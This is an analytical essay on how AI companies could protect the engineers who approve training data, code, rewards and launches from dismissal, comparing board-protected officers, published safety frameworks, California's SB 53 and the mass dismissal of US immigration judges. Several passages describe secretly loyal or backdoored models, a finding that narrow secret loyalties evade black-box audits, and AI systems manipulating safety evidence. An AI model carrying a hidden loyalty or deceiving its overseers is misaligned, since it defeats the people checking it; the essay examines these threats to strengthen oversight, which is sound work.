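# Protecting many approvers from dismissal: how an AI company could shield the engineers who sign off training runs

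## Why protecting one head of oversight may not protect a training run

Removal protection is any rule that limits an employer's power to dismiss someone or remove them from a role. Legislators have mostly written such rules for one named officer at a time, such as a bank's head of risk. At the companies that build the most advanced AI models, however, dozens of engineers may have to approve parts of the work that produces a model, and leaders who want a particular result could pressure or replace those engineers one by one. No AI company has publicly described a full scheme for protecting such a group, so anyone designing one has to borrow from labour law, economics, the experience of judges and tribunals, and aviation, where Boeing employees grant approvals on behalf of the US regulator.

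### Training runs and their approval points

In a training run, a company makes an AI model or changes an existing one. Software feeds the model data, compares the output with a target, and adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. It repeats this an enormous number of times, often over weeks or months. Pre-training comes first and uses very large collections of text, much of it from the public internet. Post-training uses smaller, mostly private datasets and usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program (a "grader") gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

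Developers train a model's behaviour rather than write it line by line, so nobody can read it from the finished weights with much confidence. Much of the control has to come from people who check what goes into training. Someone has to approve the data and the filters that screen it, changes to the training code, and the reward, since the model will tend towards whatever scores well. Someone also has to approve launching the run, continuing it after a problem, and releasing the finished weights, whether to customers or only to the company's own staff. An approver here is an employee whose sign-off the company requires before a run, or a change to its data, code or reward, can go ahead.

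Multi-party authorization is a control under which no one can make such a change alone. An engineer proposes the change, and the system holds it until one or more other people have examined it and signed with their own credentials. A log that nobody can edit records the names. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call for this control over dataset changes, data filter updates, and deployment. At deployment, they also want an independent check that the model going into service matches the authorized one. They admit that many such security measures slow work down, which keeps companies from adopting them. Applying the control to code, reward and launch is a natural extension, but it goes beyond their list.

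How easily a leader can get around the engineers depends on the approval rule. If any two of forty qualified engineers can approve a change, the leader needs only two who will approve whatever leadership wants, from loyalty or fear, even if the other thirty-eight object. If each area has one responsible engineer and all of them must agree, a single refusal stops the run, but the leader then has only one person to overcome, and that person has a manager, a salary and a place in the next layoff ranking. Under both rules, the control depends on who is in the group, which the employer decides.

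### Why leaders are part of the threat

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve one person or group. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare a secretly loyal model to a human spy, who appears to respect the law and the common good while working for somebody else. They worry that a small group could use such models to take political power. They think government officials or foreign adversaries might plant a secret loyalty, but that the leaders of AI projects present the greatest risk, so they ask developers to build security that holds even against senior executives.

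Executives differ from other insiders in ways that directly affect approval. They can often override security controls, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. They can also pass off unusual access as a business need, and they may have influence over internal reviews. An executive who cannot persuade a reviewer may still be able to choose a different one.

Nobody knows how likely any of this is. Davidson and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. Banerjee and Aarne rank foreign states as the likeliest attackers and insiders as only moderately likely. They add that junior engineers who work directly on training are also a danger, which is a problem for any plan that makes those engineers harder to dismiss. They also judged that the models of the time could not scheme on someone's behalf, but expected that this could change soon.

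The evidence is better on where a check would do most good. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that testing small finished models from the outside rarely exposed a narrow secret loyalty, but inspecting the training data did pick up the offending examples. These results may not carry over to the largest models. Still, they favour requiring human approval before and during a run, not only at release. The UK's AI Security Institute has moved in the same direction on broader grounds. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as now emerging earlier, during development.

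Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they are somewhat reassured by safeguards that no leader can remove alone. A reviewer whom the leader can dismiss at will is not one of these.

### One protected officer

Most private employment in the United States is at will, so an employer may end it at any time for any reason that no law or contract forbids. Legislators and regulators in the United States and Europe have given special protection to certain officers whose job includes objecting. Under Article 38(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organization may not dismiss or penalize its data protection officer for performing the officer's tasks, or instruct the officer how to perform them. Under Article 76 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, a bank may not remove its head of risk management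 without prior approval from its directors, acting in their role as overseers of management. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15Fk-1 requires a majority of the board to approve the removal of the chief compliance officer at a dealer in security-based swaps, a class of derivative.

The European data rule restricts the reasons for dismissing an officer, while the other two move the decision up to the board. Moving the decision does little to protect the officer if the leader also controls the board. A more basic limit here is that all three rules protect only the officer and give no added protection to the people who supply the officer with facts.

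In a hypothetical case, a company has forty approvers and a head of oversight whom only the board can remove. The chief executive wants a run to go ahead with a dataset that several approvers question because nobody will document where part of it came from. In March, two of the doubters move to a product team with a raise. In May, the company lays off five more, based on a ranking by their managers. Three others resign over the summer after poor bonuses. The replacements come from a group close to the chief executive and have never refused anything. By September, the dataset has every required signature. The head of oversight, who is still in the job and has the same protection as before, finds the file in order and signs it.

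Only five of the ten departures in this story were dismissals, all of them layoffs, so a rule against unfair dismissal would have covered at most half of the departures, even if it protected all forty approvers. To cover more, the rule would have to prohibit adverse action, meaning any harm an employer can do to a worker, and even then it would miss the two who left with a raise.

Real reorganizations are much harder to interpret. In August 2026, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the work of its preparedness team among existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this, telling TNW that the company had not disbanded the team and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The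 episode shows that a company can have a head of safety while outsiders are unable to agree on what has happened to the staff below, though it is not evidence of retaliation.

There are still reasonable arguments for protecting one person. If a company dismisses a well-known head of oversight, the board has to discuss it, journalists will ask why, and an interested regulator will hear about it the same day. If ten of forty engineers leave over six months, it looks like ordinary turnover, and some of it will be. The company can also give one officer a direct line to the board, independent lawyers, and enough severance to afford to refuse a sign-off, which it could hardly do for forty engineers. Responsibility is clearer too, because an officer who alone answers for a run cannot assume, as each of forty reviewers can, that somebody else has caught the problem. Finally, protecting one job costs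 far less than protecting forty, and it shields fewer people who ought to go.

Much of this seems right, and it is a reason to keep a strong officer in any design. But it doesn't address what the officer knows. A large run involves more changes to data, code and reward than one person can examine, so the head of oversight mostly decides on the basis of what the approvers report. If the approvers have become compliant, even an independent officer has no reliable information to act on. The disagreement is therefore about whether an officer could detect tampering without honest approvers. If so, protecting only the officer may be enough, and take fewer resources. An intermediate design would keep the officer as the visible figure and give them a say over the removal of any approver, which would extend some of the officer's protection to the approvers.

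### What companies publish about approval

The main public evidence on who approves training runs is the companies' own safety frameworks, which deal mostly with decisions made at the top of the company. The frameworks began as voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that they have served as a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, gives the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The board and the trust must themselves approve the risk report only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little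 to risks that other developers already create. The policy does not include a sign-off by engineers or a special procedure for removing the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Under the policy, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk reports, and anyone on the staff can report a suspected breach, anonymously if they wish. Anthropic promises to protect those who report from retaliation, but it is less clear whether that promise would cover an engineer who merely declines to approve a dataset. In its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone, Anthropic also expects that very capable models will require controls on insiders up to and including the chief executive. Yet its published approval procedure still ends with the chief executive and one other officer.

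OpenAI's arrangements changed during 2026. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with the *Preparedness Framework* and is tied more closely to legal definitions. The *Preparedness Framework* focuses on deployment and sets requirements during development only for models that reach its highest capability level.

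OpenAI announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. Under a new alert procedure, automated monitoring pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. People well below the executive level thus have a duty to stop work even when that may be very expensive, but the announcement includes no protection against removal for those who do so.

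A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a "safety case", a full argument from evidence of the sort that aviation and nuclear power use. Two Chinese press accounts, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* and 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), describe the approval steps. After the safety case is complete, another team member looks for holes in it, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run alone. OpenAI was already putting the guidelines into practice and expected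 to revise them.

Three vetoes are better than one, since a leader would have to win over or replace three people. But executives hold all three, and research heads and vice-presidents both review the safety case and, according to 凤凰网, answer for it in their performance reviews. The person who writes the dissent report is the only one lower down with a formal part in the decision, and can object but not veto. According to 卜, a run also pauses automatically if no one acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This provision depends less on anyone's courage, because a manager has nobody to pressure, at least until someone has to clear the alert.

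AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies, which is changing what all these people do. Banerjee and Aarne cite an early case, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who reported that AI had written all of his contributions in December 2025. An approver cannot read every line of such code, and increasingly judges whether the tests, automated reviews and explanations are good enough. Some of the checking is automated too. OpenAI's September guidelines, as 卜 describes them, combine automated and human review of datasets and use AI agents to find and repair faulty training environments. Anthropic plans to have AI analyse logs of all critical development work for suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders, and for training that departs from its published principles. It also warns that, with very capable models, much of the evidence about safety could come from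 systems able to manipulate it.

This gives reasons both for protecting one officer and for protecting many. An officer with independent AI tools could examine far more of a run than any person could before, which strengthens the case for protecting one post, provided that the leaders who want the run do not control the tools. But leaders have always needed many employees to cooperate, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI to remove that need, so that a chief executive could direct an AI workforce to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models without any other human knowing. If so, a compulsory human signature would be one of the few points at which somebody could still refuse. A company that needs fewer engineers would also find it easier to justify dismissing a particular approver.

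## What dismissing some decision-makers does to the rest: US immigration judges

If a leader dismisses three of forty approvers and the other thirty-seven go on deciding as before, the leader has only three vacancies to fill and must keep removing people one at a time. If the others start approving what the leader wants because they fear for their jobs, three dismissals may be enough. How much protection a group needs therefore depends on how its members behave after colleagues are dismissed. Little public evidence on this comes from AI companies, but a good deal comes from the US immigration courts. The Trump administration has dismissed more than a hundred immigration judges since early 2025, although it changed much else at the same time.

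### A large group with wide discretion

Immigration judges decide whether the government may deport someone and whether that person qualifies for asylum, a protection for people who face persecution on grounds such as religion, nationality or political opinion. They work for the Justice Department, not the judiciary, and exercise powers that belong to the attorney general, but regulations require them to use independent judgment in each case. Either side may appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, also part of the Justice Department.

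The law gives these judges a lot of discretion. According to *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026), 23 judges in Los Angeles each heard at least 50 cases from Chinese applicants, and their grant rates ranged from 9% to 81%. Even without the highest and lowest rates, the range was 50 percentage points. An engineer judging whether a dataset's documentation is good enough probably has similar discretion, though this is an inference. Pressure can influence discretionary decisions without anyone breaking a rule.

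Immigration judges used to have very secure jobs. After a two-year probationary period, the department normally made them permanent. Civil service law then allowed it to dismiss them only for cause and with at least 30 days' written notice, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Jackler v. Merit Systems Protection Board*. Arwen Swink, who joined in 2016, told Mathur and Bustillo (2026), in *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges*, that colleagues used to joke that a judge would have to turn up with a bloody axe to lose the job.

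### Who left, and who replaced them

The US had 735 immigration judges at the end of September 2024, according to *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) by TRAC, a research project long associated with Syracuse University. TRAC counts 279 judges who resigned or lost their jobs over the next two fiscal years, equal to about 38% of that total. Under President Biden, an average of 5% left each year. NOTUS's *Deportations Are Spiking. Judges Say Their Hands Are Being Forced* (August 2026) reports that around 125 judges were dismissed and about 100 more retired or took incentives to leave. Nearly all of the dismissed judges received only a short email citing the president's constitutional authority.

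The dismissed judges had granted asylum more often than their colleagues. *Immigration judges are purged as Trump speeds deportations*, the Miami Herald's reprint of a New York Times investigation from April 2026, compares grant rates under the current administration. Judges who later lost their jobs had granted asylum to 46% of applicants, those who remained to 15%, and new hires to roughly 6%. The New York judges whom the department dismissed on 1 December 2025 had granted 85.5% of claims on average, more than 20 percentage points above the city's earlier average, according to *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* (Schuettler, 2025).

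Some strict judges were dismissed too. Law360's *Judges See An Immigration Court Gutted From Inside* reports that one Boston judge had denied 76% of claims, well above the national average, and still received the standard letter. ABA Journal's *Trump administration fires immigration judges* describes seven dismissals in San Francisco. Five of those judges granted relief more often than their colleagues, but one had the lowest rate in the court. The administration may also have considered judges' backgrounds. Michigan Public's *The DOJ has been firing judges with immigrant defense backgrounds*, an NPR analysis of 70 dismissals, found that about 44% of the judges had defended immigrants and had never worked for the Department of Homeland Security, which seeks deportations. That was more than double the share who had worked only on the government's side.

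The Justice Department denies choosing judges by their previous careers. It told NPR that it assesses all judges on conduct, impartiality, adherence to the law, productivity and professionalism, and it disputed NPR's count. It also says that the Biden administration forced the courts into a de facto amnesty, and that the department is restoring their integrity. In an August 2025 memo, quoted in part by California Insider, the courts' acting director argued that judges with outlying statistics might be biased or failing to apply the law. Given a range from 9% to 81% in one city, a manager would have good reason to look into that. But the argument applies to both ends of the range, and the dismissed judges were mainly at one end. The administration can also point out that the backlog has fallen from a peak of about 4 million cases to around 3.2 million, and that in 2022 the Biden administration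 let go at least six judges appointed under Trump.

Dismissing so many experienced people reduced the number of asylum decisions, but apparently not for long. TRAC found that decisions had dropped to 8,800 by November and December 2025, then rose above 14,000 in March and again in June 2026. By late August the department had hired 192 permanent judges and 53 temporary ones that year. According to NOTUS, it had also dropped some of its requirements for relevant experience, and a sitting judge said that the recruits were getting less training. Scarce expertise may therefore not protect AI approvers, because a company could also replace them quickly by lowering its requirements for the role.

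### Why fewer people received asylum

Judges granted more than half of asylum claims at one point in Biden's term. According to TRAC, the rate was down to 32% by the end of his term and 5.5% in June 2026, when judges granted asylum to 771 people. The fall therefore began well before the dismissals, though it has generally been faster since.

Removing the judges who granted most often must have contributed to the fall in the grant rate, but a rough calculation suggests that it explains only a small part. Suppose that 100 of 750 judges granted 46% of claims and the other 650 granted 15%, with equal caseloads. The overall rate would be about 19%. Removing the 100 would lower it to 15%, and replacing them with new judges who granted 6% would lower it to just under 14%. Even if new hires decided half of all cases, the rate would still be above 10%. These numbers are only a guide, because the Times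 and TRAC measure the rate differently and the 15% is an average over a period when grants were falling. Still, changing the judges alone can hardly explain a fall from 32% to 5.5%. The judges who stayed must have been deciding differently, or deciding different cases, or both.

The cases did change. Most of the dismissed judges around San Francisco had granted close to 90% of claims or more, but KTVU's *Trump administration fires at least 15 immigration judges in Bay Area* reports that for 13 of the 15, most applicants came from India, many of them Sikhs from Punjab, so the judges' high grant rates may partly reflect who applied. Andrew Arthur, a former immigration judge, attributes the national decline to Biden's policies. His *White House Declares the 'Era of Amnesty' in the Immigration Courts* (2026) argues that the Biden administration released millions of migrants at the border with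 hardly any screening of their claims, so many weak cases reached the courts. Arthur also argues that the administration kept the earlier grant rate artificially high by dismissing or shelving nearly a million other cases, many of which would have ended in denial.

Arthur also points to abandoned claims. In the last three months of 2025, judges granted 3,250 claims and denied 21,309, a grant rate of 13%. Another 22,106 claims were abandoned, mostly, Arthur thinks, because the applicant did not appear, and including them lowers the rate to 7%. This is a fair criticism of the White House's 7% figure, but it does not seem to affect TRAC's, because TRAC's monthly totals for that period are far too small to include the abandoned claims.

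The Times reporters tested some of the other explanations. They write in the Miami Herald that rulings against people who arrived under Biden explained only part of the fall, since judges had also become stricter with people who came earlier. Broad declines remained after the reporters adjusted for date of entry, nationality and whether the applicant was detained. They do not mention adjusting for legal representation, which TRAC says often affects outcomes, and such adjustments cannot remove the effect of new rules.

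Changes in the rules are the hardest influence on judges' decisions to separate from fear of dismissal. The administration told judges to stop granting bond to people who had entered illegally, and in September 2025 the Board of Immigration Appeals ruled that judges had no authority to grant it. A judge who then refuses bond may simply be following a binding decision. As a result, more people stay in detention, and some give up their claims. Other instructions were less formal. Several judges in San Francisco told Mathur and Bustillo that officials had pushed them to grant asylum less often. In June 2025 the acting director warned in a memo that judges who favoured one side might face discipline, and accused some judges of tolerating bias in favour of immigrants. A department spokesperson replied that the memo was not an instruction to rule for either party.

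Many judges say fear did change decisions. Holly D'Andrea, who leads the judges' union and got the job during Trump's first term, told the Times that all of them were looking over their shoulders. Christopher Day, a military lawyer serving as a temporary judge, granted asylum far more often than any other temporary judge and was out within two months. Day wrote to Congress that the head of the courts had told new judges in training that the department had fired almost 100 judges and was watching the new ones very carefully. The department did not comment on this account.

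Brea Burgie's case, which NOTUS describes, is closer to what an approver might face. In January 2026 Burgie received an email threatening discipline over bond hearings, but she kept holding them, relying on a federal court's ruling. The department's first adverse action came days later, when it took away her cases involving detained immigrants. It dismissed her in June.

This testimony has weaknesses. Most of the witnesses had lost their jobs, some dismissed judges are suing, and the witnesses mostly describe their colleagues' behaviour rather than admit to changing their own rulings. Following the same judges over time would be more convincing, and TRAC has done a simple version of this. It looked at 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, with an average increase of 33 percentage points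 and a median of 28. Neither new hires nor the departure of lenient colleagues can explain this.

The comparison is the best evidence available that the judges who stayed changed their decisions, but it does not show why. It starts in 2021, so it includes several years of decline before the first dismissal. It does not adjust for changes in the law or in each judge's cases. It also leaves out judges who resigned or lost their jobs, and those who refused to change are probably overrepresented among them. A quarter of the judges in the comparison kept their jobs without becoming stricter, though some of them may already have been denying nearly everything.

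A better test would compare each judge's decisions in similar cases shortly before and after colleagues in the same court were dismissed, then compare that change with the change in courts that had no dismissals. Blasingame, Boyd and colleagues used part of this approach to study an earlier attempt to influence immigration judges, the 2018 quota policy. They examined hundreds of thousands of decisions from just before and after it took effect. Without a similar study of the dismissals, nobody can say how much of the fall came from fear, though it would be surprising if none of it did.

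The case is poor evidence about what a few quiet dismissals would do at an AI company. The department dismissed about one judge in six, tracked how often each judge granted asylum, and issued written warnings, which goes much further than removing three engineers out of forty. However, forty engineers who work together would notice three departures more readily than judges spread over more than 70 courts. The resignations may be more relevant to an AI company. Nearly as many judges left by choice as lost their jobs, some because they felt they could no longer apply the law fairly. Protection from dismissal would not stop approvers from leaving for similar reasons.

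### The courts and the power to dismiss

Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch were assistant chief immigration judges with permanent appointments, which gave them for-cause protection: the department could remove them only on certain grounds. The department dismissed both on 14 February 2025, effective the same day. They appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. An administrative judge there ordered the department to reinstate them because it had skipped the required procedure.

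On 20 March 2026 the two members of the Merit Systems Protection Board overturned that order in *Jackler and Jaroch Consolidation v. Department of Justice* (2026). They held that immigration judges are "inferior officers", a constitutional category for officials who exercise significant authority under a superior, and that Congress can protect such officers from dismissal only if they have limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. They found that immigration judges don't qualify because they use wide discretion in a field that affects foreign relations, and because their decisions become final if nobody appeals. They concluded that Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president, overrides the judges' protection, and that the board therefore has no jurisdiction to hear their appeals. In a later order, the board applied the same reasoning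 to 11 more dismissed judges.

After the first order, the department put both judges back on the payroll but kept them off the bench, saying their return would disrupt the work. This matters for designing protection, because an approver reinstated the same way would have a salary but no say over the training run.

Jackler and Jaroch have appealed to the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from most of the board's decisions. The full court agreed to hear the case without the usual first hearing before three judges, and will hear argument on 10 December 2026, according to Ricketts (2026) in *Quick Take*. The court could avoid the constitutional question. The Federal Circuit Bar Association (2026), in a brief that supports neither side, points out that the dismissal letters mentioned no instruction from the president, and that the department seems to have mistaken Jackler and Jaroch for probationary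 staff.

Meanwhile, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not limit the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, overruling a precedent from 1935. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that similar protections at other agencies, including the national labour board, now look precarious. But the Court did not decide the question for inferior officers, and on the same day it upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve. Naham's *Trump cannot simply fire 'all recently hired female immigration judges nationwide'* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 a federal district judge also rejected the argument that Article II lets the government ignore discrimination law and free speech when it dismisses immigration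 judges, in a ruling that only lets one judge's lawsuit continue.

These decisions all concern the president's control over the executive branch, so they don't limit what a private company may promise its staff. An AI company could give its approvers for-cause protection without any constitutional objection, but if it doesn't, its engineers have no civil service law to fall back on.

### Reversing a decision instead of dismissing the decision-maker

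The argument behind the dispute does apply to companies. Supporters of a broad power to dismiss appeal to accountability. The majority in *Slaughter* reasoned that voters choose one president, and that whoever uses the president's power must answer to the president, who therefore has to be able to dismiss them. Arthur similarly argues that immigration judges exercise the attorney general's authority under the attorney general's supervision, so the attorney general may tell them how to use it, within the limits of due process. A chief executive could likewise argue that the board holds them responsible for results, and that it would be unfair to have to answer for the decisions of people they can neither direct nor replace.

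Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *MSPB Strikes Down Tenure Protections for Immigration Judges*, reply that accountability depends on the power to direct subordinates and overrule their decisions, and doesn't require the power to dismiss them at will. Their main example is *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), which concerned patent office judges whose decisions no superior could review. The Supreme Court gave the head of the office the power to review those decisions and left in place the judges' protection from dismissal without cause. In *Jackler and Jaroch*, the Merit Systems Protection Board found *Arthrex* different because superiors review only some of immigration judges' decisions. Baker and colleagues answer that review in *Arthrex* was also optional. The Federal Circuit Bar Association takes no position on the outcome, but it also thinks that disagreement over a case should be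 handled through ordinary review and should not affect the judge's employment.

Baker and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument here, at least as a matter of design. When a superior reverses a decision, the record shows which decision it was and who reversed it, and other people can challenge the reasons. But hundreds of judges may shift their decisions a little after a superior dismisses a colleague without giving reasons, and nobody can identify a single case that came out differently because of it. The difficulty of interpreting TRAC's data illustrates this.

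Judges now decide 14,000 asylum claims in a busy month, and their superiors could openly review only a small share of them. An AI company probably has far fewer vetoes, though companies don't publish the numbers, so it could reasonably require a written decision to overrule each one. Open review also does little about lazy or incompetent approvers, so the company needs to keep the power to dismiss them for cause.

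Carrying the idea over to a company raises a more serious problem. An immigrant who loses before the Board of Immigration Appeals can go to an independent federal court, but in a company, the person who can overrule a veto might be the same leader who wants the tampered run. That leader would then have no need to dismiss anyone. The power to overrule would have to belong to somebody else, such as a committee of the board of directors that does not depend on that leader, and the approvers would have to see the decision and the reasons for it. The company could then still correct a mistaken veto, which meets much of the accountability objection. The approvers would still need removal protection, because if they are too frightened to veto, there is nothing to review.

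## Deciding which staff count as protected approvers

A company that wants to protect its approvers first has to decide who they are. If the definition is too narrow, leaders can get signatures from people outside it, and if it is too broad, the company will find it hard to dismiss hundreds of staff who could never have stopped a run. The definition also has to work even though the leaders it guards against control job descriptions, reporting lines and system access.

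### Title, function or register

The simplest method is to list the protected job titles, which lets employees know in advance whether they are protected. But a title is a poor guide to who can stop a run. Several AI companies call most of their technical employees "member of technical staff", so a rule based on that title would protect many people who approve nothing. A rule based on a rarer title, such as "training safety reviewer", would leave out a data engineer who signs off filter changes every week. Leaders could also shrink the protected group by renaming jobs or splitting up a team, or fill it with people they trust by giving them the title.

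A definition by function protects whoever does a certain kind of work, so it would cover the data engineer even if the engineer's title changed. But a phrase like "responsible for safety" is vague enough to describe ten people or half the company, and an employee may find out whether they are protected only by suing after a dismissal. Leaders can also avoid the protection by reassigning the work. If they give the data engineer's sign-off to a colleague in April and dismiss the engineer in June, they can say that they have not dismissed an approver.

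A register of named people removes the vagueness and lets an outsider count how many have left. But someone who approves training runs has no protection if they aren't on the list. An engineer standing in for a colleague on leave could easily be left off, while somebody who stopped approving two years ago stays on. If management keeps the register, leaders can remove doubters and add allies, whose own protection then makes them hard to remove. Somebody outside management therefore needs a say over the entries, much as the US aviation regulator, the FAA, vets Boeing's in-house approvers.

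The best option is probably to define approvers by function and use the approval software's records as the register. Under multi-party authorization, the software must already record whose credentials can satisfy each required sign-off. The company could protect everyone who has held such credentials in the past 12 months, so that revoking an engineer's credentials in April would not make it easier to dismiss them in June. A board committee independent of the chief executive could confirm new entries. This proposal is inferred from how such software works, and no AI company is known to have tried it. It would fail if the real approvals happened elsewhere, such as in a meeting or a chat thread.

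### California's definition

The nearest legal model is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

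SB 53 defines the employees it protects by their job duties. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include stealing or tampering with a model's weights, if this causes injury or loss; harm from a catastrophic risk; a loss of control that injures or kills someone; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

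A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

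It is unclear how many people SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a court could limit them to part of the safety team, or extend them to a large share of the company, because anyone in information security helps prevent unauthorized access to weights. An approver who checks datasets for tampering seems to qualify, but one who checks training code for speed and correctness may not, even though someone could use that code to plant a secret loyalty.

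Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, bars a developer from retaliating against covered employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. The section does not mention reports to journalists or the public.

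Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports each quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. That exception is useful when a report accuses the chief executive. However, the Institute expects that companies could often work out who made a report, especially if only a few people are allowed to use the channel. If three approvers reviewed a dataset and only one refused it, the company could tell who had reported it without investigating.

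The remedies are stronger than the narrow definition might suggest. Once an employee shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, which seems sensible given what happened among the immigration judges who kept their jobs. But the Institute puts the state's penalty for retaliation at no more than $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) adds that the act does not spell out back pay or damages, which will probably lead to more litigation.

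SB 53 supplements an older California law, Labor Code section 1102.5, which protects employees in every industry but only when they report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of a law or regulation. According to FindLaw's text, this applies even if reporting is part of the employee's job, which matters for approvers because their job is to raise problems. Because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own published framework, the Institute concludes that any employee can report such a breach under section 1102.5, even if they are not a covered employee under SB 53. However, section 1102.5 lets employers act against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, and much of what an approver sees is a trade secret.

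### Whether the definition is too narrow

Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered any employee, contractor, officer or board member. The San Francisco Public Press traced the narrower wording to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, and a California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of contractors among the late changes. An expert panel convened by Newsom had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told the Public Press that a whistleblower would now need a crystal ball to predict that a risk would cause enough damage.

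Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, arguing that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before the final text, warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's trade secrets by hiring one of its employees.

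The critics are right that the group is narrow and the threshold high, but the Public Press overstates the problem when its comparison table marks warnings before any harm as unprotected. Covered staff may report a danger from a catastrophic risk even if it has not caused any harm yet. Most critical safety incidents do require actual harm, but that term is used to define who is covered. Gandhi's case for a small group is about information reaching outsiders, but an engineer who vetoes a run reveals nothing to them, so the argument gives little reason to limit who has a protected veto. The better reason to limit that group is the drawback of making people hard to dismiss.

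California seems not to have changed the definition since then. SB 53's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, said in November 2025 that there were no plans to update it. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) summarizes the many other AI laws from the 2026 session, including SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff.

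No court appears to have ruled on who is a covered employee. The most relevant lawsuit so far is by Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI. Kim alleges that a supervisor rejected proposed safety measures and then dismissed Kim in September 2025, just before a presentation on AI safety to company leaders, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). xAI did not immediately comment. The dismissal came before SB 53 took effect, so the case will not settle the law's definition of a covered employee.

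Other legislatures have had to make the same choice. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act relies on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is to only one person. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which BillTrack50 lists as taking effect on 1 January 2027, repeats California's definition of a covered employee almost word for word. The narrow definition should matter less in Illinois, because the state already protects all employees who report a substantial and specific danger in good faith.

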